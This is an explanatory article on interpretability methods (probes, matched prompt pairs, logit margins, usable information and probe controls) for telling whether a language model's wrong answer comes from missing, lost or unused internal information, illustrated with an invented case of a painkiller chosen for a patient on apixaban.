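# Where information appears, persists and is used in a model: telling representation failures from decision failures

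## Three questions to ask about one wrong answer

A language model turns a text into a long series of vectors, lists of a few thousand numbers each, and computes its reply from the last of them. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such models, can record these vectors and work out what information they carry. When a model gives a wrong answer about a patient, the fact that should have prevented the error may never have entered the vectors, may have been lost before the last step, or may have been present at the last step without affecting the answer. The wrong answer reads the same in all three cases, but the recorded vectors can help researchers tell which one occurred.

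The running example is an invented case. A doctor writes in a note that a 74-year-old man with a painful knee takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). A colleague pastes the note into a model, asks which painkiller the man should take, and asks for only the name of one drug. The model answers "ibuprofen".

Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class of drugs that injure the lining of the stomach and gut. These injuries can bleed badly in someone whose blood clots slowly. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a review for prescribers, treats avoiding NSAIDs as central to prevention. It cites a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants, in which NSAID use was associated with about twice the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding (adjusted hazard ratio 2.24, 95% confidence interval 1.61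 to 3.11). We assume the right answer here is paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). We call the fact we need to trace, "this patient currently takes an anticoagulant", the *property*.

### From the note to the answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "apixaban" may well become three of them. Each token starts out as a vector from a fixed table, and a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, then revises it again and again. The vector that the model holds for one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ as

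$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathsf{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathsf{Norm}(h_{\leq i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathsf{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathsf{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attn stands for attention, which mixes in information from this position and earlier ones. It is the only route by which one position can affect another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position by itself.

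The subscript $\leq i$ means that information flows only forwards through the text. If the note had read "apixaban, stopped in March", the hidden states at "apixaban" would be the same as for a patient who still takes it, and only the positions from "stopped" onwards could encode that the patient had stopped. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its contribution to the vector it receives, so information tends to persist until a later contribution cancels or outweighs it.

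The model produces its answer from the final position of the prompt, the *answer position*. (The experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) intervene at exactly this spot: they replace one vector there, leave the model and the prompt alone, and can therefore trace any change in the answer to that vector.) The last hidden state at the answer position is the *decision layer*. The model rescales it once more and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a *logit*, the score of that token before the scores become probabilities. If each drug's first token stands for the drug, and $h$ is the decision layer, then the lead of the right answer over its rival is

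$$z_{\text{paracetamol}} - z_{\text{ibuprofen}} = (u_{\text{paracetamol}} - u_{\text{ibuprofen}}) \cdot \mathsf{Norm}(h)$$

with $u$ for the stored vectors. This is the *logit margin*. When it is negative, a model that always picks the top-scoring token will not write "paracetamol".

So the choice between the two drugs depends on one weighted sum of the numbers in the decision layer's vector. That vector can also encode the fact about the anticoagulant in a different combination of its numbers. A researcher could then easily read out the fact even though it had no effect on the choice.

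### The questions, and the failures they separate

1. Do the hidden states encode the property, and with the right value?
2. Does the property reach the decision layer in usable form, and in time?
3. Does the answer depend on it?

If the hidden states lack the property or encode a wrong value for it, the model has a *representation failure*. For example, "apixaban" may have been so rare in the training text that nothing in the vectors links the drug to anticoagulants. Or the note may say "warfarin stopped, apixaban started", and the vectors encode that the patient has stopped taking anticoagulants altogether. Encoding a wrong value is called *misencoding*. Researchers usually look for the property with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read it from hidden states, and they call the property *decodable* if the probe beats a stated baseline on held-out cases.

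In a *transmission failure*, the hidden states encode the property correctly, for example over the medication line, but it doesn't reach the decision layer in a form the model can use. Attention at the answer position may go to the words about the knee instead of the drug list. The fact may appear only in the last layer or two, after the layers that could have computed what it implies for NSAIDs. Or a later layer may erase it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports such overwriting in models that miscount repeated tokens and so, judged by their output alone, seem unable to count. The correct count is readable from the first layer on, but some 85 to 93% of the way through the network, an MLP block triggered by the prompt's format overwrites it with a fixed wrong number.

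In a *decision failure*, the property reaches the decision layer but has no effect on the answer or is outweighed by something else. Suppose the logit margin of paracetamol over ibuprofen is −1.5, and that it would be −3.5 for the same man without apixaban. The anticoagulant has then shifted the choice in the right direction, raising the probability of paracetamol from about 3% to about 18%, counting only these two drugs. Ibuprofen is still more likely, perhaps because texts about sore knees mention it so often. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and an answer can depend on the property and still be a decision failure.

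*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes real models in a similar state. A probe read the direction of cause and effect from their hidden states with an accuracy of at least 0.94, and the models were nearly always right when they could answer with A or B. When they had to answer Yes or No, a confident wrong answer could override the same information. Since the information was good enough for one answer format, its quality is unlikely to explain the Yes/No errors.

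Diagnosis is less certain from behaviour alone. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gave fast decision models a goal, four rules with a default action, a record of events that settled eight yes-or-no facts, and nine actions to choose from. Some models could read the facts and apply the rules when each was tested separately, yet picked the right action from the raw record only about 79% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Seven of eight further models decided perfectly when given the facts alone, so trouble with the rules doesn't explain their errors. The title implies that the models had the facts and chose badly anyway. That may be right, but a transmission failure would give the same figures, because a question about a fact and a request for a decision are different prompts, and a fact that the model retrieves for the first may never reach the decision layer under the second.

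A model can also pass all three questions and still recommend something dangerous. Suppose it would recommend aspirin if this man took no apixaban, but recommends ibuprofen because he does. It learned in training that aspirin and anticoagulants shouldn't be combined, but not that the rule covers NSAIDs as a class. The hidden states encode the property, the property arrives where it is needed, and it correctly moves the answer away from aspirin, so the error comes from missing medical knowledge. Some sentences in the literature, read out of context, could even teach the model that such combinations are safer than they are. *Drug interactions with apixaban*, a systematic review, reports a phase I study in which naproxen, another NSAID, raised the body's exposure to apixaban by 54% without prolonging bleeding time to a clinically relevant degree.

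These distinctions matter because the repairs differ. Adding the guideline on NSAIDs to the prompt will help a model that lacks the rule, but not one whose vectors encode the patient as not taking anticoagulants. A misencoding calls for better handling of the notes, for instance through training on medication histories in which drugs are often switched or stopped. For a transmission failure, a developer can easily try repeating the drug list right before the question; a more thorough approach is to find the component that drops or overwrites the fact. A decision failure calls for training on the choice itself, or for a separate check that can reject the answer. A repair that works doesn't identify the failure, though. Writing "takes an anticoagulant" next to the question can fix either a misencoding or a transmission failure, and a developer who stops there won't know which notes will cause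 the next error.

### Where the distinction comes from

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they told shapes apart. Activity patterns carried information about the shape's category in both retinotopic cortex, which maps the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the lateral occipital cortex, which suggests that people's responses drew on that pattern and not on the one in retinotopic cortex.

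de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, made the point with a thermostat. The current in the wire counts as information only because the heater responds to it. An experimenter who decodes a brain signal has shown that the signal can inform an experimenter; whether any other part of the brain responds to it is a separate matter. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named the tempting inference "the decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false. Classifiers can decode visual motion better from primary visual cortex than from the region that specialises in motion, for example, so good decoding doesn't point to the place where the brain does the work. Poor decoding proves little either, since the brain may use a code that the classifier can't read.

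Later work in neuroscience measures the gap. *MINT*, a software toolbox, computes "intersection information", the part of what neurons encode about a stimulus that also informs the choice. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* found that readout depended on whether new evidence agreed with an earlier choice or cue. Its proposed explanation has the same geometry as the logit margin: readout is efficient when the direction that encodes the stimulus lines up with the direction that drives the report.

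Two papers brought the issue to language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense from those models about as well as from models trained on the usual mix. For the simplest architecture, accuracy was 82.2% against 82.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 61%, still above guessing. In an artificial task, the researchers inserted a letter at random into strings where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe detected it well above chance. None of these models were transformers, which the equations above describe.

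In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words. They deleted from its final vectors every direction from which a linear probe could read a given property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
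|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified phrase boundaries almost as well as parts of speech, but deleting phrase boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance (p = 0.871), though a correlation would be hard to detect with only six data points. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier, since deleting them from the middle layers hurt its predictions in a variant where it had to guess hidden words. The safe conclusion is that BERT's last step doesn't need them.

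A newer example involves models that write out their reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) could distinguish correct from faulty reasoning using the models' hidden states, while the confidence the models expressed in words barely differed between the two. Editing that error signal did not improve the reasoning, and the paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. One of the edits is weak evidence for this, however. It reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero because the altered vectors no longer fitted the computation around them, and breaking a model reveals little about what information it was using.

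The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction for current research, drawing on both the neuroscience and the two language-model studies. Its Principle 2 distinguishes between information that someone could decode from a representation and information that later computations do decode. Hu and colleagues write that a successful probe leaves open "whether and where that information enters the computation". They advise linking the information to a later internal state or to the model's behaviour, most commonly by removing or changing it and checking that later computations change as expected. Under Principle 3, they warn that when researchers knock out a component, others can partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects the whole system's response as well as the component's own part. For the man with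 the sore knee, it is worth checking both the internal state and the answer, because the apixaban can alter the decision layer while "ibuprofen" remains the top answer.

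## Preparing the test: the error, the property and matched prompts

A single "ibuprofen" answer is weak evidence that the model makes a consistent error. The model may give that answer once in fifty runs, or a scoring script may have picked the wrong word out of a sensible reply. A researcher who starts with the hidden states will find some difference between this run and a better one anyway, and will be tempted to blame the error on it. Researchers can guard against this using only prompts and answers, and can reuse the same prompts in the later tests.

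### The error and the property

The researcher first lists the answers that count as right. For the man with the sore knee, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are right, and "ibuprofen" and "naproxen" are wrong. The researcher also has to decide whether "ibuprofen gel" is right, since much less of the drug reaches the blood through the skin. Reading a few dozen replies by hand helps at this stage, because the required format can itself cause errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models mostly missed an asthma emergency when they had to reply with a letter but never missed it in free text. The researcher also checks how the replies begin, because the logit margin compares the first tokens of two drug names and describes the choice only if the reply begins with a drug name. If the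 model reasons in writing first, the researcher measures the margin at the end of that reasoning.

The test needs notes the model handled correctly as well as notes it got wrong. Suppose the hidden states represent the anticoagulant only weakly in ten notes the model got wrong. This can explain the errors only if the representation is stronger in the notes the model got right. The two groups should also be about equally hard, because if most of the failures involve long notes, anything that correlates with length will seem to predict failure.

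The researcher defines the property as a variable with a known value for every prompt, in this case whether the patient currently takes an anticoagulant. A note that never mentions anticoagulants gets a third value, because the patient may still be taking one. Labelling real records takes more care. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that had enough medical knowledge to spot the problem in every case that contained one, yet confused prescription records with what patients had taken. "Has a prescription for apixaban" and "takes apixaban" are different variables, and a probe trained on labels for one may be a poor guide to the other.

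The medical rule needs its own question about no particular patient, such as whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on an anticoagulant. Models are weaker on such facts than their knowledge of treatments would suggest. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compares what 574 drugs treat with the conditions that make them dangerous. Scaling up the models improved accuracy by 18.3 points on treatments but only 5.0 on dangers. But when a passage stated the danger, the models used it as well as they used a stated benefit. So if a model fails the question about the rule, the researcher can write the rule into every prompt and go on testing the patient fact.

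### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two prompts that differ only in the property. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". "Indeed" adds almost nothing to the meaning, but it takes the place of "not", so the two prompts line up word for word. This makes it easier to compare their hidden states position by position.

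A drug name is harder to replace cleanly. Swap apixaban for cetirizine, a hay-fever drug, and the note loses more than the anticoagulant, because apixaban also hints at an irregular heartbeat or a past clot. The model might also react to the word "apixaban" whatever the note says about it. Four versions of the medication line help to separate these possibilities (rivaroxaban is another anticoagulant):

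| Medication line | Takes an anticoagulant? | Names apixaban? |
|---|---|---|
| takes apixaban daily | yes | yes |
| takes rivaroxaban daily | yes | no |
| stopped apixaban in March | no | yes |
| takes cetirizine daily | no | no |

If the model's choice of painkiller varies with the middle column, the model is probably responding to the property. If the choice varies with the last column, the model is responding to a name, and will treat the man who stopped taking the drug in March as if he still took it.

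*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) pairs its test items the other way round, keeping the hospital record the same and changing the candidate drug. The model has to say whether that drug is contraindicated for the patient. These pairs test whether a model tells drugs apart, but on their own they can't show that it read the record. A model that had only learned which drugs doctors often have to avoid might do fairly well without it.

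Someone other than the writer should check every edit, because small rewrites change more than they seem to. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a physician who had seen none of the models' outputs compared 60 rewritten cases with the originals and rejected eight, four of which had softened the signs of urgency.

### Asking for the fact directly

The simplest behavioural test asks the model a different question about the same note, namely whether the patient currently takes an anticoagulant. A model that tends to say yes would pass, so the test also needs a matched question whose correct answer is no.

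Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, built such twins into a clinical test for six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read a short description and judged whether a claim followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. One item described a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a full dose of metformin, and claimed that the treatment should improve her blood sugar and protect her kidneys. The test paired this item with a true statement (the dose is contraindicated because it can cause lactic acidosis) and a false one (the dose is acceptable). Mean accuracy was 0.918 on the paired statements and 0.25 on the main task, falling to 0.04 on the group of items built like the metformin case.

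The gap is large. Jullien and colleagues attribute it to the models' lack of structured internal representations that they can combine, but their experiment observed only answers. The gap could also arise because the true statement names the danger, whereas in the main task the model has to notice it unprompted. The labels may account for some of the gap too. With three possible verdicts, guessing would score about 0.33, so a score of 0.04 means that the models kept choosing the same "wrong" verdict. In the metformin case that verdict is open to argument, because the drug may well lower this woman's blood sugar while endangering her. The set is also small, with ten examples for each of four kinds of task.

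### Every card read correctly, and still the wrong choice

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) generated their own tasks so that the labels would not be in doubt. They tested eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,600 card-selection tasks. Each card shows an item's cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists the items it is compatible with. The model sees a grid of two, four, six or eight cards, with 400 tasks at each size, and has to pick three (or both, when there are only two). The chosen cards must stay within cost and weight budgets, include a given colour, contain no more than a set number of one type, and all be compatible with one another. The researchers checked every possible combination by computer and kept only the tasks with exactly one solution.

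They then asked the model to read out all six attributes of a card. In one version the input showed that card alone, and in the other it showed the same full grid as in the selection task. A grid counted as correctly read only if the model got every attribute of every card right.

Another control, matched retrieval, used the same grid and target cards but described each target ("cost=13") and asked the model only to name the cards that fit. The model still had to find the right cards, but it no longer had to work out which ones went together.

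These are the results with eight cards. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and a dash means the model did not take that test.

| Model | Valid choice, all 400 grids | Grids read perfectly | Valid choice in those grids | Matched retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75% | 362 | 5.80% | 85.25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25% | 142 | 10.56% | 65.75% |
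| InternVL3-8B | 14.00% | 389 | 13.37% | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.75% | 8 | 12.50% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.25% | – | – | 97.50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.50% | – | – | 97.25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.75% | – | – | – |

There are 56 ways to pick three cards from eight, so random choice would succeed 1.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did slightly better than that, and it succeeded about as often on grids it misread as on grids it read perfectly. It chose validly in 21 of the 362 grids it read without error (5.8%, 95% confidence interval 3.83 to 8.71%) and in 2 of the other 38 (5.3%). If misreading caused most of its failures, the success rate should be clearly higher on the grids it read correctly.

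Gemma-3-27B read every isolated card correctly but made a valid choice in only 19.75% of the eight-card tasks. This is weaker evidence because Dai and colleagues never asked it about cards in the full grid, and a model can read isolated cards correctly but misread them in a grid. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also read every isolated card correctly, but it read the full eight-card grid perfectly only 8 times in 400.

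The four models tested on matched retrieval found the described cards in 65.75 to 97.50% of the tasks, but they made a valid selection in only 5.75 to 12.50%. Trouble locating cards or returning their names can't explain a gap that large.

The models seem to have trouble working out the solution. When another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, could reason in writing before it answered, its share of valid choices on 195 eight-card grids rose from 5.64% to 48.21%. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B only had to transcribe the cards and an ordinary program searched for the solution, the pair reached 92.25%. The property that decides the answer is which three cards belong together, and it isn't printed on any card. A model could encode every printed number correctly and never compute that property. The error would then be a representation failure, even though each individual fact was available. The apixaban case requires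 much less calculation, so these success rates can't be used to estimate how often a model will overlook a single drug in a note.

Dai and colleagues state that the main limit of their design is that the question about a card and the selection task are separate computations. A correct answer shows that the model can extract the cost of card C when a prompt asks for it, but not that the hidden states encoded that cost during the selection task. Likewise, a model may answer "yes, apixaban" when asked about anticoagulants because that question directs attention to the medication line, which the question about the knee does not. A wrong answer is more helpful for diagnosis. If the model replies across several wordings that the man takes no anticoagulant, the researcher has good reason to look for a representation failure first.

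To study the selection computation itself, the team replaced hidden states during the task. For this they needed tasks that the model solved at first but failed after they altered one card outside the solution to look attractive while remaining incompatible. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B produced 118 such cases in 4,800 attempts. Anyone planning similar experiments will probably have to discard most of the prompts.

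### Flipping the fact and measuring the shift

The second behavioural test keeps the question the same and changes the property. In the invented case, the margin of paracetamol over ibuprofen rose from −3.5 to −1.5 with apixaban in the note, but the written answer was still "ibuprofen".

Zhou and colleagues applied this test to negation, using 648 pairs of prompts and six open-weight models of roughly 7 billion parameters. Each pair has a positive prompt $P_+$ ("indeed an amphibian"), whose right answer $y_+$ might be "frog", and a negative prompt $P_-$ ("not an amphibian"), whose right answer $y_-$ might be "dog". The logit margin $\Delta(P; a, b)$ is the logit of answer $a$ minus the logit of answer $b$ after prompt $P$.

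A model is accurate on a negative prompt if $\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0$, which means that "dog" beats "frog". It is *sensitive* to the negation if

$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)$$

which requires only that "dog" does better against "frog" with "not" in the prompt than with "indeed".

The six models answered 91.8 to 96.5% of positive prompts correctly but only 45.2 to 57.6% of negative prompts, which is close to chance. Sensitivity, however, was 95.1 to 97.8%. So for Mistral-7B, the least accurate of the six on negative prompts, the word "not" moved the margin in the right direction but not past zero in about half of all pairs. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the word had no effect on the model.

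To check that the measure itself wasn't producing the effect, the team replaced the two answers in each pair with randomly chosen tokens. They repeated this 500 times for each model and never got an average shift as large as the real one. They also tested copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training. Its accuracy on negative prompts dropped sharply at first and then recovered to around half, which fits a bias towards "frog" better than it fits guessing. When the researchers blocked much of the attention in the later layers, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negative prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, so something in those layers had been counteracting the negation.

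If the margin shifts, some information about the edit must have reached the decision layer, because the model computes the margin from that layer alone. The four-line table is needed to tell whether that information was the property or just the word. The shift also doesn't show that the model inferred what the edit implied, since anything that lowers "frog" will help "dog", even if the model has no information about which animals aren't amphibians. The sensitivity score counts a shift of 0.01 the same as a shift of 5, so the average size of the shifts should be reported alongside it.

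If the margin doesn't move, the researcher learns less, because a failure of representation, transmission or decision could leave it unchanged. The researcher needs the hidden states to tell these failures apart.

### When the weights are closed

Many of the models people use run on a company's servers, so outsiders can't record their hidden states, but they can still run behavioural tests. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open and closed models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", then asked again with "not" or another negation inserted. Among the questions each model had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Otherwise they repeated the original answer, which in the example would mean giving Madrid as a city that is not the capital. The six open models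 repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

Counting changed answers misses any shift too small to reverse the answer, including the one in the apixaban example. If a provider returns token probabilities, the researcher can compute the margin from them. Otherwise, the researcher can estimate it by repeated sampling, provided that the model draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities. In a hundred runs, the invented model would name paracetamol about 18 times with apixaban in the note and about 3 times without it. The logarithm of the ratio of paracetamol's count to the other drug's count gives margins close to −1.5 and −3.5. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the counts reflect that reasoning as well as the final choice.

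With closed weights, the investigation has to stop there. Suppose a model correctly reports that the man takes apixaban, correctly states the rule about NSAIDs, and recommends ibuprofen just as often with apixaban in the note as without it. The developer then knows that the recommendation doesn't depend on the apixaban, and can test whether a reworded prompt helps. But the model's answers alone can't establish which of the three failures caused the error.

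## Finding where the property is encoded

With open weights, a researcher can record the hidden states behind the answer "ibuprofen" and look in them for the fact that the man takes an anticoagulant. The model computes every hidden state from the prompt, which contains the word "apixaban", so the fact is trivially present in the literal sense that someone could recover the word from the vectors with enough effort. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the same point about deterministic models in general. The input already constrains the hidden states, so an experiment can only show how the model represents and organises what the input contained.

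### Usable information

A better question is whether a reader with limited means can get at the fact. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages as an example. Such messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans (mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another), but they are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. For a hidden state $h$ and a property $y$, the usable information, or V-information, is

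$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$$

Both terms are averages of surprise, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that a predictor gives to the true value. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest average that any predictor in the family achieves without seeing $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$ is the lowest it achieves with $h$. If half the patients take an anticoagulant, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier reduces the average surprise to 0.3 bits, $h$ contains 0.7 bits of information about anticoagulant use that linear classifiers can use.

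*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for a single case. With the same patients, a classifier that gives the true value a probability of 90% gains 0.85 bits on that note. At 10% it loses 2.3 bits, so its prediction would have been better without the hidden state. Many such losses among a model's errors would suggest that the model misencodes the property.

Processing a message can't add mutual information, but it can add usable information, as decryption does. So if linear classifiers can extract more information about anticoagulants from the hidden states after layer 12 than from the starting vectors, the model has partly linked the drug's name to the property by that point. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures the usable information a hidden state adds beyond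 another variable, such as the note's word count.

All of these quantities depend on the family of predictors, which is why *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader". The language model's later layers are a different reader from the researcher's classifier. Still, a small experiment suggests that linear readability also affects how well models learn. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters to answer questions about a scene, such as the shape of the right-hand object. Different models received the scene in different codes, each of which fully determined the answer. Linear classifiers recovered the features with 0.95 accuracy from one code but only 0.58 from a more tangled one. When training included only a few examples of one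 type of question, models given the tangled code did worst on that type, scoring 14.7 points below those given the most readable code. This result may not hold for models a million times larger.

### Training the probe

A linear probe estimates the probability $p$ that the patient takes an anticoagulant:

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot h_i^{(l)} + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, and $b$ is a constant. The researcher runs the language model on several hundred labelled notes, records this vector for each note, and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model, to minimise the average surprise. A penalty on large weights is necessary because a few thousand weights can fit a few hundred notes perfectly by chance.

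The researcher then scores the probe on notes left out of training, usually by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random patient on an anticoagulant above a random patient who isn't on one. Guessing gives 0.5. The test notes should use different templates from the training notes, such as "apixaban continued at discharge" instead of "takes apixaban daily". Leaving a whole drug out of training also helps. If a probe trained on apixaban and warfarin still works on rivaroxaban, it has learned more than those two names. All notes about one patient should be on the same side of the split.

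Even so, 0.5 is often too low a baseline. Take equal numbers of the four medication lines used earlier (takes apixaban, takes rivaroxaban, stopped apixaban, takes cetirizine). A classifier that used only the drug's name could rank rivaroxaban first, apixaban second and cetirizine last. It would reach an AUROC of 0.875 without distinguishing patients who take apixaban from those who stopped. A harder set uses the same words in every note, contrasting "stopped cetirizine, takes apixaban" with "stopped apixaban, takes cetirizine", and includes each version with its clauses in both orders. The words alone no longer separate the two classes, so a probe can beat 0.5 only if something has connected the verb to the right drug.

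Repeating the training for every layer and for several positions gives a map. These AUROC figures are invented, for the harder set and a model with 32 layers:

| Position | Starting vectors | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of "apixaban" | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| End of the medication line | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Answer position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
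| Average over all tokens | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In this example, the property becomes readable at the drug's position within eight layers, once attention has brought in information from the verb. It becomes readable at the answer position much later. If the note read "apixaban, stopped in March", the drug's token could not reflect the verb, because the verb would come after it.

Averaging over all tokens is convenient when nobody knows where the fact is encoded, but it can mislead. On the original four lines, a linear probe using this average could classify every note correctly by adding points for any anticoagulant's name and subtracting points for "stopped", even though the model may never have combined those two clues.

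There is no standard place to look for a property in a real model. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) probed four vision-language models at the last image token and near the end of the prompt. Probes at the image token better predicted whether the model would recognise the object, while probes near the end of the prompt better predicted whether it would answer correctly. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) found that an object's material was already readable in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while its colour became readable mainly in the late layers.

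A map with four positions and 33 sets of vectors has 132 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by chance, so the researcher should pick the cell on one set of notes and report its score on another. The researcher should also check that each probe reads the intended position. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, disclose that for about half of their reasoning traces, the position they read for the final step was in an earlier step.

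### What else could explain a good score

A high AUROC on held-out notes still has several dull explanations, and each needs its own control:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorised which names go with which label |
| Text-only classifier | The probe relies on surface wording |
| Baseline that sees only the answer options | The list of options gives the property away |
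| Notes with the medication line deleted | The probe infers the drug from the rest of the note |
| Training and testing on different data sources | The probe recognises a hospital's style |

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden states, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that merely learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb". The researcher gives every word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe on these labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the drug notes, a coin flip would assign "yes" or "no" to each drug name. A probe that learns these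 random labels nearly as well as the real ones may have memorised names. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

The same idea works for shortcuts other than names. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will produce a correct direct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions relied on more than position.

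Both low and high selectivity can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels for the same words. By that measure it looked like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. Hidden states encode which word they belong to, so a probe can learn a random label for each word from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task, so the best way to solve that task is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the property is missing. A probe that simply reacted to the word "stopped" could be highly selective, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property than the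 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of the hidden states, which reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurately the probe predicts them.

The text-only classifier controls for clues in the text, such as the word "stopped". Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict from hidden states whether a model's long mathematical reasoning had led to a correct answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models they tested. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion one. The researchers had decided beforehand that the probe would count as using information in the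 hidden states only if it beat the text classifier by 0.05, which it didn't for either model. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the prediction, however. A simpler classifier on the same eleven features scored lower, so using it as the baseline would have exaggerated the probe's advantage.

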